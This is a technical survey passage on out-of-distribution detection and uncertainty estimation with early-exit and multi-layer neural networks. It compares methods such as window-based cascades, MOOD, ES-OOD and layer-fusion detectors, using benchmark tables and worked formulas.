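An early-exit ensemble uses the same amount of computation on every input, even when the extra predictions cannot affect the decision. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that most uses of uncertainty end in a choice between accepting and rejecting, so more computation is worthwhile only if it might change that choice.

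Suppose a system may answer the 800 images it is most confident about, out of 1,000. Xia and Bouganis use a window around this threshold, and would send the images ranked from about 700 to 900 to a second network. For those images, a small change in the score can turn a rejection into an acceptance. An ordinary early-exit rule would send the least confident images, but the image ranked 990th will almost certainly be rejected whatever the second network predicts. If both networks are the same size, the window reduces the average computation per image from 2 network runs to 1.2.

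This was tested on ImageNet with pairs of separately trained networks. The table shows the results for ResNet-50. Coverage is the share of images the system answers when up to 5% of its answers may be wrong.

| System | Coverage at 5% error (%) | Error when answering 80% of images (%) | Computation (billion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2 | 12.9 | 4.1 |
| Both networks on every image | 57.5 | 11.7 | 8.2 |
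| Second network only inside the window | 57.0 | 11.9 | 4.9 |

The window kept most of the benefit of the second network with about a fifth of its computation. However, it works for only one threshold, so an operator who changes the threshold must also move the window. The method is also poorly suited to measures such as AUROC, which average over all thresholds.

Xia and Bouganis also compared a pair of networks with one larger network. At rejecting errors on familiar images, a pair that ran on every image was slightly worse than the larger network at small compute budgets and could be better at large ones. With the window, the pair was better at every budget tested. A pair of EfficientNet-B2 networks accepted about as many images at a 5% error rate as a single EfficientNet-B4, with less than 30% of the computation.

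The difference was more consistent for novelty detection. The tests used two OOD sets, one with varied objects and one with plants, and averaged the energy scores of the two networks. Adding a second network reliably reduced the share of OOD images accepted, whereas enlarging a single network did not, and sometimes increased it. Independently trained networks therefore contribute something that extra size does not, and exits would need to do the same.

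The window also worked on the exits of an MSDNet. Xia and Bouganis moved borderline images from exit 3 to exit 5, which is more accurate. They did not average the exits, so this result is not evidence that exits form a good ensemble.

Novel inputs can remove much of the efficiency gain. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images must lie among the least typical familiar scores, and many OOD images score in the same range. These OOD images fall inside the window, so they all go to the second network. Resetting the window using the scores of unlabelled test inputs restored the efficiency in an experiment where half the inputs were OOD, but a real system would first have to collect enough of these scores.

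### Votes across several multi-exit networks

SQUAD, by Gambella and colleagues, avoids sharing weights between the exits it compares by training three separate multi-exit networks and comparing their exits at the same depth. At each depth, the exits vote in order of how much computation they need, and voting stops when two agree. If all three differ, the input continues to the next blocks.

Agreement alone is not enough to stop. The system also calculates a lower bound on the mean confidence μ of the n exits that voted for the winning class:

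μ − t · s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of their confidences, and t comes from a standard statistical table for a one-sided 95% bound. With three networks, the vote ends at the second matching answer, so n is 2 and t is 6.31. If the two exits have confidences of 0.97 and 0.95, their mean is 0.96 but the bound is about 0.90. This is below the threshold of 0.95 used for CIFAR-10, so the input would continue. A small difference in confidence can therefore make an input fail the test, but two exits that are both 0.99 confident in the same wrong answer would pass it.

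On CIFAR-100, SQUAD reached 82.2% accuracy. An ordinary ensemble of three networks reached 85.5% with 2.3 times SQUAD's total computation. NACHOS, a single early-exit network, reached 79.3% with about a third of SQUAD's computation. SQUAD's networks run in parallel, so its delay was about the same as NACHOS's.

Gambella and colleagues chose the three networks partly for their diversity. On CIFAR-100, pairs of these networks disagreed on an average of 21% of images at the first exit and 17.5% at the last, compared with 13% in the ordinary ensemble. More disagreement is not necessarily better, because networks that make more errors have more chances to differ, and the ordinary ensemble was more accurate.

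They also report an ECE of 1.7% on CIFAR-10, lower than the 2.5% for QUTE and 3.3% for an early-exit ensemble. But the QUTE and ensemble figures match those that Ghanathe and Wilton obtained with a much smaller network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of voting. The voting design was not tested on OOD inputs, but it has three separately trained first blocks, any of which might prevent a false agreement on an unfamiliar image.

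### Evidence that only accumulates

Averaging allows a later exit to make the ensemble less certain. Some sequential methods rule this out for at least one of their measures. Huang (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing*, describes a network that updates a belief in steps. (This is not the Huang who designed MSDNet.) The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible set of class probabilities. It has one positive number α_c for each class, which acts as a count of the evidence for that class. All the counts start at 1, and each step adds a new amount:

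α_c(new) = α_c(old) + e_c, with e_c > 0

The predicted probability of class c is α_c / A, where A is the sum of all the counts. The uncertainty is C / A, where C is the number of classes. Since every e_c is positive, A rises and the uncertainty falls at every step, whatever the input is. Each step is a visit to a small expert network, and all the experts read the same set of features. "Depth" therefore means the number of visits, not the layer of a backbone.

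With ten digit classes, A starts at 10 and the uncertainty at 1. Suppose the input is a shoe, and three experts each add 0.5 to every class. The predicted probabilities sensibly stay at 0.1, but A rises to 25 and the uncertainty falls to 0.4, even though the added evidence doesn't favour any digit.

The total, A, also does not show whether the experts disagree. If the first expert adds 9 to the digit 3, the second adds 9 to the digit 8, and both add almost nothing elsewhere, A is about 28. A would be the same if both had added 9 to the 3. De Jong and colleagues make a relevant distinction between vacuity, which is a lack of evidence, and dissonance, which is conflict within the evidence. C / A measures only vacuity. Detecting the conflict requires examining the predicted probabilities, which are 0.36 for each of the two digits when the experts disagree and 0.68 for the 3 when they agree.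 The entropy of the Dirichlet distribution can also respond to conflict, and Huang notes that it may rise briefly when new evidence contradicts the old.

Huang proposes that the network decline to answer when its uncertainty is too high. Uncertainty falls at every step, so the cut-off should depend on how many steps the input has taken and how much evidence familiar inputs normally collect by then. Even with such a cut-off, the method works only if the experts give little evidence for novel inputs, which the training loss does not ensure. If feature collapse makes a shoe look like a 3, each expert may add evidence for 3, and the network will become more certain of that answer with every step.

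## Detecting novelty from one chosen exit

A detector can judge each input from a single exit chosen for that input, instead of averaging or voting across several exits. This assumes that each OOD input is easiest to detect at a particular depth. A plain blue square may stand out from photographs of animals after a few layers, while an unfamiliar animal may look ordinary until late layers combine its parts. A detector that could identify the right depth could use the most informative exit and skip the layers after it.

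Early-exit classifiers choose an exit by confidence, but confidence is unreliable for inputs unlike the training data. A novelty detector therefore needs another way to choose the exit. It also has to compare scores from different exits, because one input may leave at exit 1 and the next at exit 5.

### File size as a guide to depth

MOOD, which Lin and colleagues published in 2021, chooses the exit by the size of the compressed image. PNG compression loses no information and stores flat areas and repeated patterns in few bytes, so a handwritten digit makes a smaller file than a photograph of a forest. If L(x) is the file size of image x and L_max is the largest file size among the ID images, the normalised complexity is L(x) / L_max. In a network with k exits, image x leaves at exit

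I(x) = min( ⌈k · L(x) / L_max⌉, k )

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With five exits, a complexity of 0.5 gives 2.5, which rounds up to exit 3. The minimum covers images that compress worse than any ID image, which go to the last exit. Compressing a small image takes about 0.35 milliseconds, against 20 for the network.

The network stops at the chosen exit and calculates a novelty score there. If the score is high enough, it also returns that exit's class, so familiar images can exit early too.

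File size is only a rough guide to the depth an image needs. A blurred photograph of an unknown animal compresses well and goes to an early exit, although recognising the animal as new may take many layers. Random noise hardly compresses, so it goes to the last exit, although an early layer might be enough to detect it.

### One scale for all exits

MOOD's novelty score is based on the energy score, which measures the overall level of the logits. That level differs between exits. An energy that is typical of familiar images at exit 5 may be unusual at exit 1, so a single threshold on the raw scores would treat the exits unequally. MOOD therefore subtracts the average score of ID images at the same exit:

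Aᵢ(x) = −Eᵢ(x) − mean over ID images of [−Eᵢ]

Here Eᵢ(x) is the energy at exit i, and Aᵢ(x) is the adjusted energy score. An average familiar image scores zero at every exit.

Suppose the ID averages of −E are 6 at exit 1 and 12 at exit 5. Image A leaves at exit 1 with a −E of 7, and image B leaves at exit 5 with a −E of 10. B looks more familiar on the raw scores. Subtracting each exit's average gives +1 for A and −2 for B, so A looks more familiar after the correction.

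Lin and colleagues derive the correction by treating energy as a measure of how likely an image is. Any energy function defines a probability density

pᵢ(x) = exp(−Eᵢ(x)) / Zᵢ

where Zᵢ is the integral of exp(−Eᵢ(x)) over all possible images and makes the density integrate to one. Taking logarithms gives

log pᵢ(x) = −Eᵢ(x) − log Zᵢ

With one exit, log Zᵢ is the same for every image and does not affect the ranking. With several exits it varies, and nobody can calculate it for a real network. It cancels when one subtracts the ID average, because it appears in both terms:

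Aᵢ(x) = log pᵢ(x) − mean over ID images of [log pᵢ]

The algebra is correct, but pᵢ need not resemble the distribution of the training images. Cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not those probabilities. If a digit classifier were altered to add 5 to all its logits whenever it processed a shoe, its training loss would stay the same, but its density would make shoes about 148 times as likely relative to digits as before. The derivation therefore does not explain why energy often works as a novelty score.

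The correction can be justified without the likelihood, because it aligns the exits' scores so that they can share one threshold. However, it aligns only the averages, not the spread. If scores for ID images vary by about 1 around the average at exit 1 and by about 4 at exit 5, an adjusted score of −2 is unusual at exit 1 and ordinary at exit 5. The averages are also calculated over all ID images, although exit 1 receives only those that compress well.

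The correction helped a little. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, it raised MOOD's average AUROC from 84.3% to 85.1% and lowered its FPR95 from 60.4% to 57.1%.

### What MOOD achieved in 2021

Lin and colleagues tested MOOD on a five-exit MSDNet with ten OOD sets. They report that it reduced computation by 22% on average, and by up to 71% on a set of simple images. The table gives the averages for CIFAR-100, with computation in millions of operations per image.

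| Exit used | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Accuracy on ID images (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit 1 | 77.7 | 70.8 | 65.4 | 27 |
| Always exit 2 | 83.1 | 57.2 | 71.2 | 52 |
| Always exit 3 | 84.7 | 57.8 | 74.3 | 69 |
| Always exit 4 | 85.3 | 57.1 | 75.1 | 88 |
| Always exit 5 | 84.5 | 59.2 | 75.4 | 105 |
| MOOD | 85.1 | 57.1 | 75.3 | 79 |

MOOD did slightly better than the last exit, but no better than always using exit 4. These gaps are too small to show that choosing an exit for each image improves detection. Over five training runs, MOOD's AUROC averaged 85.0% with a reported spread of about 0.3 points, and switching the compression format from PNG to JPEG2000 raised it by half a point. The results do support the claim that MOOD can save computation without a clear loss in detection or accuracy. But always using exit 4 is a strong alternative, since it needs only about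 11% more computation than MOOD and no rule for choosing exits.

The savings are averages over OOD images, many of which are very simple. CIFAR-100 images are harder to compress than the average image in the ten OOD sets, so a system that receives mostly familiar photographs would probably save less.

### The relationship between complexity and depth

Lin and colleagues' detailed results give little support for their conclusion that simple OOD images are best detected at early exits and complex ones at late exits. The table lists the ten datasets by average file size, from smallest to largest. "Best exit" is the exit with the highest AUROC when every image uses the same exit.

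| OOD set | Mean file size (bytes) | CIFAR-10: best exit | Last exit, AUROC | MOOD, AUROC | CIFAR-100: best exit | Last exit, AUROC | MOOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 456 | 5 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 3 | 94.5 | 91.3 |
| K-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 799 | 4 | 98.4 | 99.9 | 4 | 94.2 | 97.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 917 | 4 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 4 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| LSUN (cropped scenes) | 1,498 | 3 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 2 | 95.0 | 96.8 |
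| SVHN | 1,736 | 4 | 92.8 | 96.5 | 3 | 81.3 | 85.9 |
| Textures | 2,165 | 3 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 5 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| STL10 (objects) | 2,222 | 3 | 60.2 | 61.3 | 5 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Places365 | 2,255 | 3 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 4 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| iSUN (shrunken scenes) | 2,690 | 2 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 4 | 78.6 | 77.8 |
| LSUN (shrunken scenes) | 2,695 | 2 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 3 | 78.3 | 77.6 |

Exit 1 is never the best. On CIFAR-10 the pattern is reversed, with the simplest set easiest to detect at the last exit and the two most complex sets easiest at exit 2, while CIFAR-100 shows no clear trend. Always using exit 3 on CIFAR-10 gave an average AUROC of 92.5%, higher than MOOD's 91.3%, but MOOD had a lower FPR95 (28.3% against 31.0%).

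The odd result on the shrunken scenes may be due to how the images were resized. Wang, Zhao and Chen (2024), in *Efficient out-of-distribution detection via layer-adaptive scoring and early stopping*, found that shrinking images by linear interpolation, as earlier studies often did, leaves jagged artefacts that make OOD images easy to detect. An early exit could detect these artefacts without using any information about the scene's content.

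### How much file size detects by itself

Almost all of MOOD's advantage over the last exit comes from the five sets with the smallest files. For CIFAR-10, MOOD's AUROC averaged 99.1% on those five sets, compared with 97.7% for the last exit. On the other five sets, the averages were 83.5% and 83.3%.

On the simple sets, MOOD did better than every fixed exit in nine of the ten tests, counting both ID datasets. This is surprising because Lin and colleagues describe the best fixed exit as an upper bound on MOOD's performance. The likely reason is that file size also affects the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar images. MOOD scores most digits at exit 1 and most photographs at later exits, so the two groups' scores can end up further apart than they would at any single exit.

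File size alone would probably be a good detector on these sets. The average MNIST file is a fifth the size of the average CIFAR-10 file, so a rule that rejects unusually small files would catch most digits. Lin and colleagues cite a detector by Serrà and colleagues that corrects a generative model's likelihoods for compressed file size. Its best version separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 95%, compared with 64% for a plain generative model (Glow) and 96% for MOOD.

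The missing control is therefore a detector that uses only file size. Without it, it is unclear how much of MOOD's success on simple images comes from its exits. File size should be nearly useless when CIFAR-100 is the OOD set for CIFAR-10, because the average sizes are 2,247 and 2,271 bytes. MOOD's AUROC on that pair was 84%.

### Stopping at the first alarm

Lin and colleagues also tried a greedy rule that does not use file size. The network checks the exits in order and rejects the image at the first exit where the image's adjusted energy is below a threshold. Each exit's threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. On CIFAR-100, this rule had an FPR95 of 66.4% and an AUROC of 84.0%, compared with 57.1% and 85.1% for MOOD. Choosing an exit at random gave 60.8% and 83.0%.

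Their explanation is that thresholds set without OOD data do not indicate which exit is best for an OOD image. False alarms also accumulate over the exits, as errors do with separate prediction sets. If each exit passed 95% of familiar images and the exits made independent errors, only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of those images would pass all five checks. Keeping 95% of them would require looser thresholds, which would let more novel images through. This could explain why FPR95 suffered so much more than AUROC.

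### A separate detector at every layer

Wang and colleagues address this accumulation. Their method, ES-OOD, attaches a novelty detector, instead of a classifier, to each layer of an ordinary network. It extends LA-OOD, a 2022 method that looks for the best layer for each input and trains without OOD examples.

Each detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the features of the training images. Its score for an image with features x is

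C(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²)

The xᵢ are the features of training images, the αᵢ are learned weights, and γ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. The sum is large when x lies close to heavily weighted training images. The offset ρ places the boundary at zero, so a positive score means that the image lies outside it. The method averages each feature over all positions in the image before applying the detector, and its final score is the highest from any layer:

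s(x) = max over layers ℓ of Cℓ(x)

An image therefore counts as novel if it looks strange at any depth. Unlike MOOD, this rule does not require predicting the best depth in advance, but it requires running every layer to find the maximum.

To stop earlier, ES-OOD converts each layer's score into a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the scores of training images, which it assumes follow a bell curve. The result is closer to a percentile than a probability, though Wang and colleagues call it the probability that the image is OOD. A value of 0.99 means that about 99% of familiar images would score lower. The network stops when a set number of layers have exceeded 0.99.

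Requiring several votes reduces false alarms. VGG-16 has 13 such detectors, and if each raised a false alarm on 1% of familiar images independently, about 12% of those images would set off at least one. Only about 0.03% would set off three or more. Real layers tend to make errors on the same images, so the reduction is smaller. The number of votes required does depend on OOD data, because Wang and colleagues chose it using 500 OOD images.

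The experiments covered three networks and five out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, including a synthetic one of single-colour images. The table shows AUROCs for the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. The last row gives the share of computation that early stopping saves.

| Method | LSUN | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | Textures | Plain colours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 75.6 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 75.3 | 55.2 | 72.7 |
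| ODIN | 77.5 | 81.3 | 84.2 | 78.9 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| ES-OOD, all layers | 65.3 | 75.8 | 84.6 | 91.4 | 99.8 | 83.4 |
| ES-OOD, early stopping | 65.5 | 74.8 | 85.0 | 87.1 | 91.3 | 80.7 |
| Computation saved (%) | 5 | 12 | 13 | 37 | 65 | 26 |

ES-OOD has the best average because it is much better on textures and plain colours. On the two sets with complicated scenes and objects, it is worse than a score from the last layer. Without the plain colours, ODIN would have the higher average on this network, though not on the other two trained on CIFAR-100. Whether shallow layers appear to help can therefore depend on the test sets.

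A VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 gives clearer evidence that different depths hold different information. On a mixture of all five sets, the AUROC of a single layer rose from 60% at layer 1 to 90% at layer 3, fell to 66% at layer 9 and rose again to 92% at layer 13. Taking the maximum score over all layers gave 94%. The early detectors mostly caught images with unusual colours and textures, and the last ones caught unfamiliar objects and scenes.

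Part of the gain may come from changes to the backbone. ES-OOD alternates between fitting the detectors and adjusting the network's weights to reduce both the classification loss and the detectors' losses. Its early stopping saves computation only on inputs it rejects, because every image it accepts must pass through the whole network.

### Nearest neighbours at each exit

*Exploiting epistemic uncertainty at inference time for early-exit power saving* (Dymond, Stein and Gunn, 2023) describes a method that lets a network classify or reject an image early, and applies it to a ResNet-18 with four exits, trained on CIFAR-10. At each exit, the network first computes the entropy of its prediction and returns a class if the entropy is low enough. Otherwise, it measures the distance from the image's features to those of the 50th nearest training image and rejects the image if that distance is too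 large. If neither condition holds, the next block runs.

The distances distinguish unfamiliar images better at some exits than at others.

| OOD set | Exit 1, AUROC (%) | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62 | 74 | 84 | 85 |
| SVHN | 65 | 95 | 93 | 88 |
| Textures | 69 | 81 | 88 | 90 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67 | 80 | 88 | 89 |

House numbers are easiest to detect at exit 2, and the other three sets, including textures, at the last exit. The texture result contradicts the idea that early layers are best for texture. ES-OOD found otherwise, but the networks and detectors differ too much to say why.

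Dymond and colleagues tested the whole system on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. When they allowed accuracy on familiar images to fall to 99% of its original level, the system rejected 13% of the CIFAR-100 images and 33% of the textures at its best setting. Allowing accuracy to fall to 95% raised these figures to 42% and 67%. With the rejection threshold for the 95% level, the largest reduction in computation compared with ordinary early exiting ranged from 15% to 24%, depending on the OOD set.

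These rates are fairly low partly because the entropy check comes first. If the network makes a confident prediction for an unfamiliar image, the system assigns it a class without measuring its distance. This affects texture images, many of which had low entropy at the first exit. Checking the distance first would avoid the problem, but would require searching the stored training features for every image, including easy ones.

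The best exit also depends on how strong an anomaly is. Dymond and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to make the network misclassify them. Later exits detected small alterations better, while the first exit detected the largest ones best.

*SkipOOD* (Haque, 2024) places a detector at each gate of a network that can skip some of its layers. This cut the use of computing resources by nearly 50%, and detection was competitive.

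### What shallow layers can judge

Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Halt the Hallucination*, object to MOOD's use of early exits. They argue that a shallow layer lacks the wider context needed to judge what an image means, and should reject only low-level anomalies such as noise. In their method, Cascaded Early Rejection, an image must pass a series of checks, and only the final layer classifies it.

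The first check measures fine detail. It applies a Laplacian filter to the first layer's features, comparing each position with its neighbours. The response is strong at edges and in noise, and weak in smooth areas. The method averages the logarithms of the strongest channels' responses and rejects an image if this average falls outside the normal range for familiar images. It can therefore reject images for being too smooth as well as too noisy.

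The second check uses a modified energy score at an intermediate layer. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary energy depends too much on the size of the features there. In a simplified case where every logit equals α‖z‖, with ‖z‖ the length of the feature vector, the score for C classes is

−E = α‖z‖ + log C

Strong edges or noise produce large features, so the score marks the image as familiar. Equal logits are an extreme case, because they would give every class the same probability, but the problem also arises with ordinary logits. If a classifier has no constant terms, doubling the features doubles the logits. Doubling logits of (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) raises −E from 2.4 to 4.1, although the features point in the same direction. MOOD's correction does not help, because it subtracts the same average from both scores.

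Peng and colleagues remove the effect by dividing the features by their length:

E(z) = −log Σⱼ exp( κⱼ · zᵀμⱼ / ‖z‖ )

Here μⱼ is the average direction of class j's training features, and κⱼ adjusts for how closely they cluster around it. The score depends only on how well the direction of z matches the classes.

Adding the two checks to PALM, a detector that represents each class by several typical feature vectors, cut computation by about 32% on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 and lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 33.6% to 22.8%. The improvement was very uneven. FPR95 fell from 34.5% to 0.05% on MNIST and from 41.6% to 24.6% on iSUN, but rose from 67.8% to 70.6% on Places365 and from 10.6% to 12.4% on LSUN. On CIFAR-10, the average barely changed, from 13.1% to 12.9%, and AUROC fell slightly.

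The checks were most useful for damaged images. On images with simulated dead pixels and stripes, like those from a faulty camera sensor, the checks cut FPR95 from PALM's 25.6% to 3.3%. This test counts damaged CIFAR-100 images as OOD, so rejecting them is correct here but would be an error in a full-spectrum evaluation.

This is some evidence for Peng and colleagues' view of shallow layers, as are the weak first exits in the other studies. However, they did not compare their method with MOOD, and they did not test on near-OOD sets, where judging meaning matters most. Their objection also applies less well to MSDNet, which MOOD uses, because MSDNet's first exit already has coarse features.

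### Choosing a depth for tables

The best depth also varies for text. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2024) found that the last layer is rarely the best one, and that an oracle that used the correct answers to choose the best layer would do far better. A working detector doesn't have those answers.

In *When Less Compute Is More*, Zhou and Akoglu (2026) evaluated both an oracle and a rule that people could use in practice. They studied three pretrained networks that detect outliers in tables, such as faults in a log of machine readings. Each network estimates how unusual rows are compared with a set of reference rows, called the context, and needs no training on the new table. To exit early, Zhou and Akoglu fed the features from an intermediate layer into the network's original, unchanged output layer. They chose one exit depth for each dataset and used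 it for every row.

With a context meant to contain only normal rows, the oracle raised average AUROC by 4.7% to 7.3% relative to the last layer, depending on the network. The oracle needs labels because it picks the layer with the highest AUROC on the test rows. Some of its gain may be luck, because among 10 or 12 equally good layers, one will usually score slightly higher than the last by chance, and the oracle always picks the highest scorer.

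The usable rule is a small additional network called a router. Zhou and Akoglu trained it on more than 200,000 synthetic datasets with known outliers, and it needs no labels for a new dataset. After each layer, the router either continues or stops, and when it stops it can return the result of any layer so far. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for the two largest benchmarks, which contain 690 and 755 real datasets.

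| Network | Benchmark | Last layer | Best single layer for all datasets (needs labels) | Router | Oracle (needs labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | OddBench | 74.0 | 74.6 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| OutFormer | OvRBench | 70.9 | 71.3 | 73.0 | 75.6 |
| ICLAD | OddBench | 76.9 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| ICLAD | OvRBench | 74.5 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| TACTIC | OddBench | 73.6 | 73.6 | 74.7 | 79.6 |
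| TACTIC | OvRBench | 71.5 | 71.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

Across three benchmarks, including a smaller third one, the router's relative gains over the last layer ranged from zero to 3.0% and were at most 45% of the oracle's. The router made the networks between 1.03 and 1.77 times as fast. MOOD fails the control comparison with the best single layer on CIFAR-100. The router passed this comparison in eight of nine cases, even though the single layer was chosen using the test labels. This is better evidence that adapting the depth can improve detection, though it concerns whole datasets and not individual inputs.

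Early layers help for a different reason here. The context may contain unnoticed outliers, which make similar outliers among the test rows look normal. Zhou and Akoglu tested this by planting a slightly altered copy of an outlier in the context. The copy's influence on the outlier's score grew with depth. Across layers, the loss of AUROC correlated with that influence at 0.99 in OutFormer, 0.93 in ICLAD and 0.55 in TACTIC.

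With outliers in the context at about their natural rate, the oracle's average gains rose to between 13% and 21%. The router's gains for OutFormer also rose, to between 5% and 10%, but for TACTIC the router did slightly worse than the last layer on all three benchmarks. These networks compare rows with one another, so their early layers do not correspond to local features in an image. Early exits helped mainly because they relied less on misleading neighbours.

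## Averaging novelty scores over several layers

Instead of picking one depth for each input, a detector can use layer fusion, which combines features or scores from several layers into one novelty score. In the simplest version, the detector calculates a score at each chosen layer and takes the average. Most layer-fusion detectors use ordinary networks, whose only exit is at the last layer. Experiments with these detectors test whether different depths hold complementary evidence, but not whether training an exit at each depth would add to that evidence.

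Almost any measure of familiarity can serve as a layer's score. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) lists several, including statistics of the layer's activations (ATS), correlations between pairs of features (GRAM), and the number of differences from familiar patterns after each feature is reduced to "on" or "off" (NAP).

### The argument for fusion

The argument for combining novelty scores from several layers assumes that different layers carry different evidence of novelty and that the last layer discards some of it. It also assumes that the combining rule preserves this evidence without obscuring it with noise from uninformative layers, and that the measured gain reflects novelty in general rather than a peculiarity of the test images.

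There is good support for the claim that evidence of novelty differs between layers. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested single layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. At each layer they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the layer's features using only a few active units, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They scored each image by the cosine similarity between its description and the average description of its predicted class. The last layer was best for NINCO, the hand-checked set of new classes, and for ImageNet-R, the drawings and sculptures of known classes. Earlier layers were better for Textures and for the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C.

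### What the last layer discards

The usual argument that the last layer loses evidence is based on neural collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven image datasets and kept training after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage because the networks' confidence can still rise.

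As training continued, the final features of all images in a class converged on the class mean. The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them. For C classes, the cosine of each angle approached −1/(C − 1), which gives the widest equal spacing possible. With ten digit classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. The classifier's weights lined up with the class means, so the network in effect assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean.

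In a fully collapsed digit classifier, every training image of a 3 has the same final features, whatever its slant or thickness. Earlier layers still hold those details. Papyan and colleagues measured neural collapse on the training images. Neural collapse does not imply feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar image, such as a shoe, has the same final features as a 3.

Neural collapse might even make novelty easier to detect, because an unfamiliar image that lands between a few tight clusters stands out. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared layers of a VGG-17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using four OOD datasets. Layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting novelty (correlation 0.77) but worse as a basis for learning new classes (correlation −0.60). Deep layers differ from shallow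 ones in other ways too, so these correlations do not prove that collapse improves detection, but they suggest that the last layer is often the best single layer for detecting novelty. Earlier layers can still help with novelties that show up in the detail that later layers discard.

### When an equal average helps

Suppose each of two layers gives a novelty score that follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, for both ID and OOD images. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances between the ID and OOD means at the two layers. The AUROC of a single layer is Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores have a correlation of r within each group, their average separates the groups by

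d_avg = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + r))

standard deviations. The average of the two means cannot be further apart than the better layer's means. Any gain has to come from the smaller spread of the averaged scores.

Suppose the last layer has a separation of 2, which gives an AUROC of 92%. The table shows the effect of averaging its score with another layer's.

| Separation at the other layer | AUROC of the average, independent scores (%) | AUROC of the average, correlation of 0.5 (%) |
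|---|---|---|
| 0 (uninformative) | 84 | 79 |
| 1 | 93 | 89 |
| 2 (equally good) | 98 | 95 |

If two layers' scores are independent, their average separates worse than the stronger layer alone when the weaker layer has less than √2 − 1, or 41%, of the stronger layer's separation. This threshold rises to 73% at a correlation of 0.5 and 90% at 0.8. Some correlation is likely because layers of one network process the same image in sequence.

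Unequal weights can avoid the harm. For independent scores, the best weights are proportional to the separations, and the combined separation is √(d₁² + d₂²), which is at least as large as that of the better layer. If the other layer has a separation of 0.5, an equal average lowers the AUROC from 92.1% to 89.4%, while the best weights raise it to 92.8%. But the separation at each layer depends on the kind of novelty, so choosing the best weights requires examples of the novelty to be detected.

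### Weights learned from novel images

The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, from 2018, learns its weights from such examples. It averages the features over all positions at the end of each block, calculates a Mahalanobis score M_ℓ(x) there, and adds the scores up:

M(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ · M_ℓ(x)

Logistic regression sets the weights α_ℓ to separate ID images from OOD images in a validation set. A layer that does not help gets a weight close to zero.

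Another component of the detector changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to separate familiar images further from unfamiliar ones. The table shows how much each component contributes for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

| Layers used | Pixels changed | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | No | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| Last only | Yes | 98.3 | 7.7 |
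| All blocks | No | 98.4 | 8.6 |
| All blocks | Yes | 99.1 | 3.6 |

Using scores from all blocks cut FPR95 by about four-fifths, but changing the pixels and using only the last layer's score cut it by about as much. With the pixel change, adding the other layers lowered FPR95 only from 7.7% to 3.6%.

The validation set for these results contained 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset as the test. A real system rarely has examples of the novel inputs it will meet, so Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector without OOD images. They instead used familiar images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that shifts each pixel slightly to raise the classifier's loss. They report that performance was maintained, but this was true only for some networks. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on LSUN scenes was 98.0% with OOD tuning and 97.9% without.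 With a ResNet trained on the same images, the AUROC fell from 98.2% to 82.3%, and FPR95 on SVHN rose from 8% to 58%. The size of the pixel change was tuned in the same way, so the layer weights may not explain the whole drop.

Researchers still use this substitute. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) fits the layer weights of its multi-layer Mahalanobis baseline to FGSM images.

### Equal weights and class prototypes

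Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, avoid learned weights altogether. Their detector reads the last three stages of a convolutional network. At each stage it averages the features over all positions and scales the result to a length of 1, giving z_ℓ(x). A class's prototype p_ℓ,c is the average of these vectors over labelled ID images of that class, again scaled to a length of 1. The score is

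s(x) = average over stages ℓ of [ max over classes c of z_ℓ(x) · p_ℓ,c ]

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so every stage's score has the same upper limit. The best-matching class may differ between stages, so a photograph might match "frog" by colour at one stage and "cat" by shape at the next, and still get a high score.

Prototypes built from just 5% to 10% of the training images worked well. Equal weights gave better results than schemes that gave more weight to the earliest, middle or deepest of the three stages. All three stages are fairly late in the network, which probably helps, because an equal average needs layers of similar quality.

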